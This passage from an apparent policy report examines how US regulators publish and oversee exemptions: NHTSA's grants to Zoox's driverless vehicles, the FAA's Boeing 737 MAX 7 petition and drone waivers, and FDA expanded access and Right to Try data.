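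On August 4, 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox the exemption it had requested sixty days earlier and closed the audit. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles instead of seeking an exemption. NHTSA required Zoox to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with federal safety standards. The summary mentions no penalty. NHTSA closed the case without a final ruling on the noncompliances, so they remained "apparent".

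The exemption was partly a success for the official route, because a company that had relied only on its own reading of the law now had to meet written conditions. But it also worked as a settlement. Vehicles that NHTSA believed were non-compliant had continued to drive on public roads, and the agency then made their operation lawful from that day on. A registry entry for August 2025 would show an ordinary demonstration exemption, and readers would learn about the three-year dispute only if the entry linked to the audit file.

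### Conditions that outsiders cannot read

NHTSA's letter to Zoox has 28 numbered conditions. Zoox could not keep any fares, and its vehicles could not exceed 25 miles per hour in San Francisco or 45 in Clark County, Nevada. Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had reported on a full month of operation and met with NHTSA. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever a vehicle was moving. Zoox had one business day to report a crash or injury and five to report other risky events, such as an unexpected lane departure. It also had to send monthly reports on mileage, system failures and hard braking, and keep video of each event for at least four months.

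An outsider can learn a lot from these detailed terms. But NHTSA withheld all the appendices, including the list of exempted vehicles and the map of permitted routes, because Zoox had asked for confidential treatment. Without the map, a resident could not check whether a Zoox vehicle was allowed on a particular street. NHTSA also redacted all of Condition 8, the software version that the vehicles had to run, and the name of a measurement that Zoox had to submit before it could go beyond 50 vehicles.

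The monthly reports go to an NHTSA email address, and the letter makes no provision for publishing them. So the public can read most of Zoox's promises but has no regular way to check whether the company kept them.

### The commercial application

Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption on August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after the demonstration letter. NHTSA's *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025) made the request public on September 25. The agency did not yet ask for comments because it still had questions for the company. Zoox's public answers are dated January 15, 2026, and further appendices followed in January and March.

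The 30-day comment period opened on March 11, 2026. According to Federal Register (2026), Zoox wanted permission for up to 2,500 vehicles a year and argued that they were at least as safe overall as compliant ones. This is a stricter test than the one for Nuro's delivery vehicle, which qualified on the low-emission ground and so only had to avoid lowering safety unreasonably. Because of the delay, commenters had a fuller file than they would have had in September, but they had only a month to respond to material that Zoox and NHTSA had exchanged over half a year.

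The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) shows 120 comments. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported the application. The Transportation Trades Department (TTD), a federation of transport unions, wanted NHTSA to reject it. TTD (2026) argued that someone might break into the vehicle's controls, and that Zoox could not meet the legal test without "comprehensive, transparent, and verifiable information" about such risks. If NHTSA granted the exemption, TTD wanted strict conditions. Redactions in Zoox's file made such information harder for commenters to check.

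### A fire scene and a recall

The application was still pending when Zoox's empty vehicle drove into the fire scene, which had no traffic cones around it, in June 2026. The vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote assistant. Zoox identified no injuries and found no similar event in its records.

Zoox notified NHTSA on June 25, the fourth business day after Saturday, June 20, and within the five business days allowed for an event without a crash or injury. Zoox's safety committee decided on July 7 to file a recall. The company finished updating the software of all 105 affected vehicles on July 15 and submitted the recall report on July 16. NHTSA acknowledged the report the same day in *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026).

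The reporting condition was clearly useful here. NHTSA separately requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but Zoox reported no collision in this case, so without the exemption NHTSA might have heard about the event much later or from the fire department. Zoox then discussed the event with the agency for about two weeks before deciding on the recall. It is harder to tell how much the condition contributed to that decision, because Zoox calls the recall voluntary and, while waiting for permission to charge passengers, had strong reasons to cooperate anyway.

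There is no sign that a public record of the exemption helped anyone find or fix the problem. The first notice went privately to NHTSA, and no outside reader found the problem or pressed for a remedy. The incident became public through the recall system, which applies to manufacturers with or without an exemption, after Zoox had already installed the fix.

The published letter is still useful for judging the incident afterwards. Condition 13 bars the vehicles from operating in heavy smoke, so Zoox may have broken it. But the letter also lets a vehicle depart temporarily from its conditions when it must in order to react safely to something unexpected. That exception would cover a vehicle that met smoke and drove out of it, though it probably wouldn't cover one whose software didn't recognise the smoke and drove it into the fire scene. Neither Zoox's recall report nor NHTSA's acknowledgement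 addresses whether Zoox broke the condition. A good registry would record the incident beside the condition and require the agency to state whether it found a breach.

### What NHTSA found in July 2026

NHTSA granted the commercial exemption two weeks after the recall filing. It runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, and covers parts of eight standards, which deal with windshield defrosting, windshield wiping, lights, rear visibility, brakes, glass, and two aspects of crash protection. NHTSA (2026) accepted that complying with those parts would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

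NHTSA's decision on Zoox addressed a narrower question than whether the company's vehicle drives safely. There are no federal performance requirements for the software that replaces a human driver. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* quotes the agency's conclusion that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption. It could ask, for example, whether the vehicle stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal. On this reading, much of the unions' objection fell outside the legal test, whether or not it was sound.

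Morrison, the agency's administrator, made the same distinction in the interview that Carrier Management carried. He was confident that Zoox's equipment exceeded the requirements for a compliant vehicle, but said the agency still had to check that the driving software would work properly. NHTSA addresses the driving system by attaching conditions to the exemption, and the statute lets it set whatever conditions it considers appropriate. A registry entry that recorded only "equivalent safety" would therefore mislead most readers, so entries should also state what the agency did not assess.

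Baker Donelson's law firm summary, *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, describes the main conditions. Many carry over from the demonstration letter, including remote assistants, weather limits, monthly reports and deadlines for reporting incidents. Zoox must also tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and the agency can order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent risk. Carscoops' *Amazon's Zoox Can Now Charge For Rides In A Car* (2026) adds that the company must publish a map of its operations and keep its remote operators in the United States. The map helps outsiders because the permitted routes were confidential a year earlier.

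NHTSA can now more easily change other terms out of public view. Historically, it attached conditions to few Part 555 exemptions and kept those conditions fixed for the life of the vehicle. For Zoox, it put the detailed operating terms into one of its new operational authorisations, which it can revise by letter. The agency argues that a service that starts in a few neighbourhoods may soon be able to handle a whole city, and that a condition written for the first stage may by then be pointless or even unsafe.

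The regulation requires a Federal Register notice when NHTSA modifies an exemption, but under the new arrangement NHTSA does not promise a comment period before it issues or changes an authorisation. Commenters in March could argue about the terms of the original exemption, though they may learn of a later expansion to new roads or worse weather only once it is in force. In this respect, the most open exemption route has become a little more like AVEP.

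Few people seem to have read the decision itself. The government's website had recorded 935 views of the 14-page grant by September 9, 2026, about six weeks after publication. Reporters and law firms shared parts of it with a larger audience, and the passage on NHTSA's limited authority probably reached more people through Axios than through the Federal Register.

### Vehicles built before the grant

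Part 555 exemptions used to cover only vehicles manufactured on or after the date a grant took effect. Zoox had already built a fleet of 105 vehicles. Its permission to demonstrate them was due to expire on August 4, 2026. Under the letter, Zoox then had 15 days to prove that it had exported or destroyed them or would keep them off public roads. NHTSA could have extended the demonstration, but Zoox still could not have kept any fares.

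On the day the Zoox grant took effect, NHTSA published an interim final rule that removed this limit and let the agency's administrator decide which vehicles an exemption covers. The rule applied immediately, and NHTSA asked for comments afterwards. It later allowed another 30 days for comments at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group. Axios reports that the exemption lets Zoox turn its demonstration fleet into a paid service.

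There is a reasonable case for the change, since a vehicle that is as safe as a compliant one isn't less safe because of when it was made. The old limit also caused trouble for established carmakers, which since 2015 have been allowed to test non-compliant vehicles on public roads without an exemption if they don't sell them. NHTSA had earlier reasoned that Congress probably meant identical vehicles to be eligible for sale if they proved equally safe, but its own regulation complicated this.

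The new rule also creates a risk that companies will build non-compliant fleets before asking permission, hoping that the investment makes a refusal harder. Under the old rule, a company that did this might never have been able to use its fleet commercially. A registry could show whether companies are building first if each entry gave the number of vehicles already built when the company applied.

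### Nuro, General Motors and the missing decisions

Zoox waited just over 11 months for its commercial exemption, and Nuro had waited about 16 months. In 2025, CBT News' *DOT fast tracks AV exemption review process* reported that only one company had received a Part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle. That company must have been Nuro. Baker Donelson describes Zoox's exemption as the first for a passenger vehicle with no manual driving controls.

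In January 2018, General Motors petitioned NHTSA for a safety exemption for an electric car without a steering wheel or pedals, to be run by its subsidiary Cruise. It later withdrew the request. It petitioned again in 2022 for a purpose-built shuttle called the Origin, but stopped work on the shuttle in 2024 and withdrew that petition too. NHTSA had published both petitions and taken comments on them, but it never ruled on either. Besides slow processing, the company also faced California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian.

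Part 555 requires NHTSA to give reasons when it grants or denies a petition, but not when a company abandons one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether NHTSA doubted the evidence in the General Motors case, lacked the staff to assess it, or was waiting for the standards to change. Without a deadline, an agency can in effect refuse a request by not acting on it, and it never has to justify doing so.

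The approval rate for exemption petitions depends on whether withdrawn petitions are counted. Of four closed petitions from Nuro, Zoox and General Motors, NHTSA granted one to Nuro and one to Zoox, and General Motors withdrew the other two. The approval rate is therefore 100% of the petitions NHTSA decided but 50% of all those closed. At least one more petition was under review in July 2026, from Robomart, which wants to run a low-speed vehicle with no driver on board. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced that a notice seeking comments would follow an initial evaluation. A useful registry would list pending and withdrawn petitions with their dates, so that readers could see how long each company waited.

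### Will Tesla need an exemption?

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. As of an August 2026 Axios report, Tesla had not applied for an exemption and seemed unlikely to. It expected to certify the car itself once NHTSA removed the rules that prevented it from doing so. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Lyft, told Axios that the Zoox decision helps Tesla because NHTSA has stated on the record that driving software is not central to meeting the standards. Critics of Tesla's camera-only system could no longer argue that its performance prevents the company from certifying the car.

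That solves only part of Tesla's problem. The audit of Zoox was about missing mirrors, wipers, and hand and foot controls, and in 2025 NHTSA still held that the standards required some of them. A Cybercab certified under the same wording could face the same audit. NHTSA's plans to rewrite the standards would help more. Zoox needed relief from eight standards. By July 2026, the agency had proposed changes to three of them and announced plans to change another four, leaving only the standard on glass. It expects that once it has finished, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary."

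The limits and delays of a Part 555 exemption, rather than the publicity, probably deter Tesla, although its use of a less visible route to get what Zoox got through a public one could look like displacement. An exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 vehicles a year, and it builds far too many cars to use the hardship ground. It would also face a wait of uncertain length and would need to renew after two years. A large manufacturer would have good reasons to avoid this process even if NHTSA kept every application secret.

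If NHTSA finishes changing the standards and Tesla then certifies a car that meets them, nobody will have evaded anything. The public will have had a chance to comment on a rule for the whole industry, which is what ACUS recommends when an agency keeps granting similar exemptions. It would be much closer to displacement if Tesla certified the Cybercab under the existing wording and NHTSA chose not to investigate. For comparison, NHTSA demanded an explanation from Zoox within ten weeks of that company's certification and opened an audit within about eight months.

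If Tesla lawfully self-certified the Cybercab, the car would be subject to none of the conditions NHTSA attached to Zoox's exemption, such as the monthly reports, the public map and the agency's power to stop the whole fleet. Tesla would still have to report certain crashes under NHTSA's general order, although the agency removed some types of crash from it in 2025. But if a Cybercab drove into a fire scene without hitting anything, the order would not require a report. Tesla would have to notify NHTSA only if it concluded that the car had a safety defect.

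## Aviation exemptions and drone waivers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has granted far more exemptions than NHTSA. It exempted more than 5,500 commercial drone operators between September 2014 and the summer of 2016.

The FAA has two main systems for granting exceptions to its rules. Under Part 11 of its regulations, a company can petition for an exemption from an aviation safety rule, and the FAA opens a public docket for the petition. Part 107, which covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds, has a simpler system of waivers for a few operating limits, such as the ban on flying a drone out of the operator's sight. The FAA lists each waiver as a row in an online table.

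### Boeing's petition for the 737 MAX 7

A Part 11 petitioner must explain why the exemption would be in the public interest and show either that it would not adversely affect safety or that it would be at least as safe as following the rule. The FAA normally publishes a summary of the petition, takes comments for about three weeks and posts them unedited in the docket.

Boeing uses this procedure routinely. FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023), published on December 4, was at least the fifth such notice about Boeing that year. It listed the affected rules by number and described the request in two sentences. Boeing wanted to certify the 737 MAX 7, the smallest of its new MAX jets, even though the system that keeps ice off the engine inlets could overheat and damage the inlets. The exemption would have lasted until May 31, 2026, while Boeing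 designed a fix.

The hazard was already public. In August 2023 the FAA had issued *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023), an order covering the MAX models already in service. If pilots left the system on in dry air for more than five minutes, the carbon-composite inlet could overheat, break up and throw debris into the cabin or the tail. Pilots therefore had to switch it off after leaving icy air, with no cockpit alert to remind them. The FAA could let existing jets fly on those terms, but a new model had to meet every rule before it could carry passengers.

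Boeing argued that a breakup was extremely improbable because it would take several independent failures. The MAX fleet had flown more than 6.5 million hours without a reported case of parts coming off for this reason. Boeing also said the MAX 7 would be as safe as the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which were already in service. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules*, a Seattle Times report from January 5, 2024, called the petition "little noticed". Two retired FAA safety engineers saw no evidence that it would take several failures, since one pilot forgetting a switch would be enough. They advised the Foundation for Aviation Safety, a group founded by a former Boeing manager, which filed an objection on Christmas Eve, two days before comments closed. John Cox, an independent safety consultant, also recommended refusal. He accepted the pilot procedure for jets already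 in service, because the alternative was to ground them, but not for a model that had yet to enter service.

These objections do not seem to have swayed the FAA. According to The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*, at the end of 2023 the agency looked likely to grant the petition as early as January. On January 5, a piece of fuselage blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The accident was unrelated to the anti-ice system, but it put Boeing's whole approach to safety under scrutiny. Senator Duckworth, who chaired the aviation safety subcommittee, wrote to the FAA on January 24 to oppose the exemption (Duckworth, 2024) and met Boeing's chief executive the next day. Boeing withdrew the petition on January 29. According to FlightGlobal, the company said it was still confident that the request followed "established FAA processes".

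The blowout was probably decisive. Bloomberg News' *Boeing Pulls Max 7 Safety Waiver Request in Bow to Pressure* (2024) also links the withdrawal to the accident. In the deterrence model's terms, outsiders had examined the petition and recognised its weakness by Christmas, but Boeing had little to lose by pursuing it until the accident made the issue politically damaging.

I think publication still mattered, because it gave opponents a pending request to attack and a written argument to rebut. The Seattle Times report did not mention the blowout, so press interest had begun without it. If the FAA had handled the request as NHTSA handles demonstration exemptions, with no notice before the decision, senators might have learned of it only after the MAX 7 had its certificate. However, the prospect of publication did not deter Boeing, which filed knowing that the petition would be public.

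Because of the withdrawal, the FAA never had to rule, and it never stated publicly whether Boeing's evidence met the legal test. General Motors' petitions for driverless cars also ended without a ruling. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 kept flying under the pilot procedure. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after requiring Boeing to redesign the anti-ice system, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). That was two months after the exemption would have expired, although other safety changes also delayed certification.

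### What the FAA knew about 5,500 drone operators

Before 2016 the FAA had no general rule for small commercial drones, so a company that wanted to film a house or survey a field from the air needed an exemption. Congress had authorised these in Section 333 of a 2012 law. The first reviews took as long as 215 days. In 2015 the FAA switched to a template that let it quickly approve applicants whose plans closely resembled an exemption already granted. Contractors went through a checklist, and FAA staff did a final review. Monthly grants rose from 34 in March 2015 to 314 in May.

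The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, examined this system between October 2015 and October 2016 for its report *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). Auditors watched staff process applications, read a selection of exemptions, and reviewed inspection, enforcement and incident records. They also interviewed air traffic controllers and staff from four of the FAA's 77 local oversight offices. They chose those four because drones were especially active there, so the audit is good evidence of how oversight worked but cannot show what share of operators broke their conditions.

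The office that handled exemptions tracked holders only by the mailing address on the application, which was often that of the lawyer who had filed it. The exemption came with permission to fly almost anywhere in the country below 400 feet, away from airports, and one operator flew in 12 places across six states in one month. The FAA posted the exemptions online, but nobody could search them by zip code. Local inspectors got no notice when an operator was approved to fly in their area, and they could not find out from the public record.

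The agency's air traffic branch had better information. Exemption holders had to send it monthly reports on their aircraft, locations and any incidents, but it shared them with the inspectors' branch only on request. One operator's reports showed that for four months it had flown at night and without a registration number on the drone, both of which broke the exemption's conditions. An inspector discovered this only after a complaint led to an investigation and the reports were requested. Zoox's monthly reports to NHTSA could be equally useless if nobody reads them.

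The FAA did not check, before or after approval, whether operators understood the conditions of their exemptions or could meet them. One operator flew a mile from a major airport, although his exemption required an agreement with the airport for any flight within five nautical miles. He told the local FAA office that he had not read and understood the exemption, and received a warning letter.

The FAA considered small drones low-risk, so it did not prioritize planned inspections, and inspectors mostly responded to reported incidents. By April 2016 the agency had begun 30 enforcement actions against drone operators of all kinds, collected $22,805 in penalties, and sent at least 625 educational letters. It accepted all six of the audit's recommendations and said it had already carried out four, including periodic inspections, but the auditors asked for proof.

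### The public list of drone waivers

Part 107 took effect in August 2016 and made most of these exemptions unnecessary. It let qualified operators fly small drones by day, below 400 feet and within sight. Anyone who wanted to exceed certain limits could apply for a waiver by showing an equivalent level of safety. The FAA publishes the successful applications in *Part 107 Waivers Issued*, a table with five columns.

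| Column | What it contains | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Date of issuance | When the FAA granted the waiver | How long the applicant waited |
| Expiration date | When the waiver ends | Whether it renews an earlier one |
| Company name | The holder, blank for some individuals | Where the holder flies |
| Responsible person | A name, with a link to the waiver document | Whether anyone has inspected the operation |
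| Waivered regulation | Section numbers, such as 107.31 for flying out of sight | Why the FAA thought the flights would be safe |

The search box accepts only the name of a company or a responsible person. A resident who sees a drone overhead at night cannot search by place, and a researcher who wants every waiver for flights over crowds cannot search by rule. The table leaves out refusals and does not record flights made or incidents. The FAA publishes reports of drone sightings separately, but these often cannot be matched to a waiver because the witness rarely knows whose drone it was.

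The missing refusals matter because there were so many. In April 2017 the FAA reported more than 1,000 applications and 300 approvals, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *DOT Inspector General Reviewing FAA Drone Waiver Process*. Those totals did not separate refusals from pending applications. A second audit, covering both approvals and oversight, ran from May 2017 to September 2018. The resulting report, DOT Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), found that the FAA had turned down 73% of requests for operational waivers, such as those for flights over people or out of sight. At that rate, about 270 refusals are missing from the public table for every 100 waivers in it.

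The FAA also had difficulty explaining refusals to the applicants themselves. The auditors warned that delays and poor communication could lead more operators to skip the process and fly without approval. This displacement would be particularly bad because those operators would have no registry entry and no waiver conditions to follow.

Oversight had improved less than the FAA's response to the first audit suggested. The agency now had guidance for planning annual inspections, but few operators had received one, and inspectors still had limited access to data on operators and risks. The eight new recommendations included telling local offices how to obtain the FAA's own information on waiver holders and inspecting a sample of commercial operators for two years. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the FAA disagreed that it needed two more years of sample inspections but agreed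 to add new drone oversight items to its national work programme by August 2019.

The FAA's incident data were also weak. *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, questioned the accuracy and completeness of the FAA's records of unsafe drone use. In a later report, the GAO found that nine of the 11 law enforcement bodies it consulted thought officers might not know how to respond to a drone incident or what to tell the FAA. Even a table with an incident column would therefore have had many gaps.

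### From night waivers to a general rule

Most early drone waivers allowed flying at night. The Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade group, analysed 1,960 waivers that the FAA had granted by August 15, 2018. General Aviation News' *FAA grants nearly 2,000 waivers for drones* (2018) reports that about 1,800 of them, nearly 92%, allowed night flights. Only 23 allowed flights beyond the operator's sight, and 13 allowed flights over people. More than 90% of the waivers granted to companies went to those with annual revenue below $1 million.

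AUVSI's president, Brian Wynne, used the figures to argue that the FAA should write rules for these flights instead of giving permission case by case, a step ACUS recommends in such cases. The list made it easy for an outsider to show the pattern, and the outsider who did represented companies that wanted fewer restrictions. Olken's results in Indonesia suggest that a reader of such a list would have that kind of stake.

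On January 15, 2021, the FAA published a rule that allowed routine drone flights at night. The agency cancelled all night waivers on May 17, and everyone flying at night then had to follow the new rule. The rule requires anti-collision lights visible for three miles and training that covers night flying. The FAA had typically put similar conditions in its night waivers, so operators had already tried out the main safeguards.

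The public record probably did more to show that a rule was needed than to show that it was safe. A count of waivers cannot give an accident rate. Suppose 1,000 waiver holders have ten accidents between them. The rate is one accident per 1,000 flights if each holder has flown ten times, but one per 100,000 if each has flown 1,000 times. The table lists neither accidents nor flights. The FAA could have collected both numbers from waiver holders, and the 2018 audit concluded that the agency was missing opportunities to gather information that would help shape its rules.

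More than two years passed between AUVSI's analysis and the night rule. Security concerns had delayed the proposal on flights over people, and the industry saw remote identification, a way to tell who is flying a drone, as the key to further progress. The FAA published its remote identification rule on the same day as the night rule. Most drones that need registration must now broadcast their identity and position in flight. This helps with the problem that the 2016 auditors found, but the broadcasts add nothing to the public waiver list.

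### Flights beyond the operator's sight

The waivers now look quite different. On one page of the FAA's list, 18 of 25 entries allow flights beyond the operator's sight, compared with 23 of the 1,960 waivers in AUVSI's analysis. One page is not a representative sample, and the share would have risen anyway when night waivers ended, but the difference is very large. Eleven of the 25 entries belong to police forces, sheriffs and similar agencies, and all 11 waive the same three sections, which cover flying out of sight, over people and over moving vehicles. The FAA seems to be granting one standard permission repeatedly, as it did with night flying.

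*Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the FAA's proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight, could make them routine for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries. The FAA missed Congress's December 2026 deadline for the final version, which was still under federal review five months after the agency submitted it, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Meanwhile, the FAA continues to run trials. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) describes a second phase of the agency's BEYOND programme, which will study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

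If Part 108 replaces these waivers as the 2021 rule replaced those for night flying, police forces and delivery companies will no longer need individual waivers listed in the table. Residents' ability to find out who is flying drones over them would then depend on what the final rule requires operators to report and how much of that the FAA publishes.

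## Compassionate use and Right to Try

Doctors in the United States have two legal ways to give a patient an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. Expanded access, the US form of what many countries call compassionate use, requires FDA permission, while the Right to Try Act of 2018 lets doctors proceed without it. Neither route has an exemption registry. The public gets mostly totals, which leave out companies' decisions on whether to supply the drug, even though most refusals seem to come from companies.

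### How expanded access works

Suppose a woman has a cancer that no approved drug has slowed, and she is too ill to qualify for a trial of a promising new one. Her doctor first asks the company developing the drug to provide it, and the company may refuse. If the company agrees, it gives the doctor a letter that allows the application to rely on the company's existing FDA file. The doctor then applies to the FDA on an 11-item form, which the agency estimates takes 45 minutes to complete.

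According to GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), the FDA applies four general tests. The disease must be serious or immediately life-threatening, there must be no comparable treatment, the potential benefit must justify the risk, and supplying the drug must not interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval. A hospital or independent ethics board must approve the treatment plan and review the patient's consent form. Treatment may begin once the FDA clears the request, or 30 days after the FDA receives it if the agency has not objected. In an emergency the FDA can give permission by telephone, and the doctor sends the paperwork and informs the ethics board afterwards.

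The doctor must report harms to the FDA and send a written summary of the results when treatment ends. A company that expects many requests can instead open a programme for a group of patients. The company then reports the harms, and the treating doctors must tell it about any serious ones.

The FDA can also change a treatment plan. It sees confidential results from the company's trials and from other patients who have received the drug, so it may know of a danger that the doctor does not. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a working group on compassionate use at New York University, told FactCheck.org that this is a reason for companies to want the FDA involved (*No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim*, 2026).

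### What Right to Try removes

Expanded access requires permission from the company, the ethics board and the FDA. *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (Bodie, 2021) explains that Right to Try requires only the company's permission. Under Right to Try, the patient must have a life-threatening disease and have exhausted the approved treatments. A doctor must certify this and confirm that the patient cannot join a trial of the drug, and the company may not pay the doctor directly for certifying. The patient must consent in writing, but the Right to Try Act does not define informed consent, and the usual federal rules on it do not apply.

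The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial, the first small test of safety in people. It must still be in active development, and the FDA must not have approved it for any use or halted its trials. The FDA's *Right to Try* page advises doctors to ask the company whether a drug qualifies. This makes Right to Try close to a self-exemption, although the doctor's certificate adds a partial outside check.

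The Act is also meant to make companies more willing to agree. It shields them from liability, and it bars the FDA from using these patients' outcomes in its review of the drug unless the company asks it to, or the agency decides that the outcomes are critical to judging the drug's safety and explains why in writing.

### What the FDA counts

The FDA publishes aggregate figures on expanded access in *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, which gives the number of requests received and allowed each year, by type of request and by the FDA centre that handled them. From fiscal year 2019 through 2023, doctors and companies filed 17,964 applications for single patients under new files, and the FDA allowed 17,806, or 99%. The GAO found the same rate for 2012 through 2015, when the FDA allowed 5,697 of 5,753 requests of all types.

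Approval rates vary between the FDA's centres. In 2023 the drug centre allowed 1,318 of 1,326 non-emergency applications of this kind, or 99%, but the centre for biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies, allowed only 173 of 192, or 90%. Readers cannot investigate the difference because the tables name no product, company or disease and give no reasons. A study cited by the GAO found that the most common reasons for refusal included incomplete applications, unsafe doses and the availability of another treatment.

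The tables also count requests, and the number of patients can be very different. One company told the GAO that 400 people had received its drug under a single group programme, and FDA officials said they kept no data on how many patients such programmes treated. In 2020, emergency applications for biological products rose from 141 to 6,292. The tables don't explain the increase, though Covid-19 is the obvious explanation.

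### Refusals that nobody records

A request reaches the FDA only after the company has agreed, so a 99% approval rate is a poor measure of a patient's chance of getting a drug. *FDA Approved Nearly All Expanded Access Requests in FY2016* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the FDA official Peter Lurie told a Senate committee about a company that had refused 98 of 160 requests for one drug in six months. If the other 62 went to the FDA and it allowed 99% of them, about 61 patients would get the drug, or 38% of those who asked. The FDA's published rate would still be 99% whether the company had refused ten requests or 150.

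That company may not be typical. The GAO said that little is known about how many requests companies deny. It collected information from a nonrepresentative sample of nine companies. Those that handled single-patient requests had received between 39 and about 800 each. They gave sensible reasons for refusing, such as a shortage of the drug or the risk that patients would stop joining trials in which they might get a placebo.

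Favouritism is very hard to detect, because the companies do most of the choosing and outsiders have no list of the patients the companies turned down. The FDA refuses so few applicants that it has little room for favouritism. If a company chose a well-connected patient over a sicker one, that would usually not count as abuse in the legal sense, because the law sets no test for the company's choice.

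Companies may favour patients who attract publicity. In March 2014, a company refused an experimental antiviral drug to a seven-year-old boy with an infection caught after a bone marrow transplant. Millions of Americans heard about him, and the company changed its decision. One manufacturer told the GAO that a refusal could bring bad publicity on social media and deter investors. But *Going “social” to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment*, a study of patients' online campaigns, calls such advocacy "of questionable impact". Without a record of the patients who asked privately, nobody can compare their success with that of patients who campaigned.

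Johnson & Johnson's drug company, Janssen, tried to deal with this problem in 2015 by sending requests for a cancer drug, with the patients' identities removed, to a committee of doctors, ethicists and patient representatives at New York University. In the second half of that year, the committee recommended approving 60 of 76 requests, and Janssen approved all 60. A committee that does not know who is asking cannot favour a famous patient, but it relies on the company to forward every request.

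Other companies could at least publish how many requests they received and refused, with the reasons grouped into a few categories. That would show which companies refuse most often. To find favouritism, someone would also have to compare the patients, which probably means letting an independent auditor read the confidential files.

### Company policies and ClinicalTrials.gov

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires companies to publish their expanded access policies. According to the law firm Mintz (2019), the requirement covers drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions and begins once a drug completes Phase 1. *Prevalence of Publicly Available Expanded Access Policies* (2018) lists what a policy must contain: contact details, the procedure for making a request, the general criteria for judging requests, the expected time to acknowledge them, and a reference to relevant information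 about access to the drug. A company may state in its policy that it grants no requests.

Many companies have not complied. *Implementation of 21st Century Cures Act Expanded Access Policies Requirements* (2021) examined 423 companies with cancer-related drugs and found public policies for 140 of them. Only 44 of those policies were complete, so about 10% of the companies had published everything the law describes. Of the companies that already had an approved drug, 57% had published a policy, compared with 28% of the rest.

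Other counts are higher. The consultancy Avalere Health found policies on the websites of 19 of 100 listed drug companies in September 2016, before the Act passed. Avalere Health's *Manufacturer’s Compassionate Use Policies* reports that the number had more than doubled when it checked again. In 2023 the trade publication Clinical Trials Arena checked several hundred US companies with drugs in phase 2 or 3 trials. *Only 51% of US companies are compliant with Expanded Access visibility laws* (2023) reports that 51% complied fully and another 10% partly. Compliance may have improved since the 2021 study, but the samples differ too much to be sure. Even full compliance would show the public only how companies say they decide, not whom they refused.

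Expanded access programmes can also have entries on ClinicalTrials.gov. *ClinicalTrials.gov as a Source of Information About Expanded Access Programs* (Borysowski and Górski, 2021) examined all 228 such entries that were registered from February 2017 through May 2020 and met its criteria, and compared them with a random sample of 220 ordinary trials registered in the same period.

| Missing from the entry | Expanded access programmes | Ordinary trials |
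|---|---|---|
| Where treatment takes place | 54% | 3% |
| Central contact person | 42% | 37% |
| Who is eligible | 18% | 0% |

Contact details were missing almost as often for ordinary trials, so the problem affects the whole registry. Missing locations were specific to expanded access, perhaps partly because some programmes treat single patients wherever their doctors work. In 14% of cases, the first entry appeared only after access had ended or paused, too late for a patient who needed the drug.

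Borysowski and Górski also searched medical journals for studies of US patients treated under expanded access and found 77 published from 2014 through 2019. Only 33 had an entry in the registry. The lack of an entry for the other 44 was not necessarily a breach, since the law requires one only when the manufacturer is also responsible for a trial of the drug that must itself be registered. An outsider who finds no entry cannot tell whether a programme is exempt from registration, unlawfully missing or non-existent.

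### The Right to Try table

A company that supplies a drug under Right to Try must report to the FDA by March 31 of the following year. The FDA then publishes a consolidated table, the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*, which contains the following figures and nothing else:

| Period | Drugs whose outcomes the FDA used to judge safety | Drugs whose sponsor asked the FDA to use outcomes | Drugs whose outcomes were not used in a review |
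|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The table omits details that each company must report to the FDA under the agency's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022). These are the drug's name, the number of doses, the number of patients, the diseases treated, and every serious adverse event the company knows of, with the outcome. A serious adverse event is a grave medical problem that occurs during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it.

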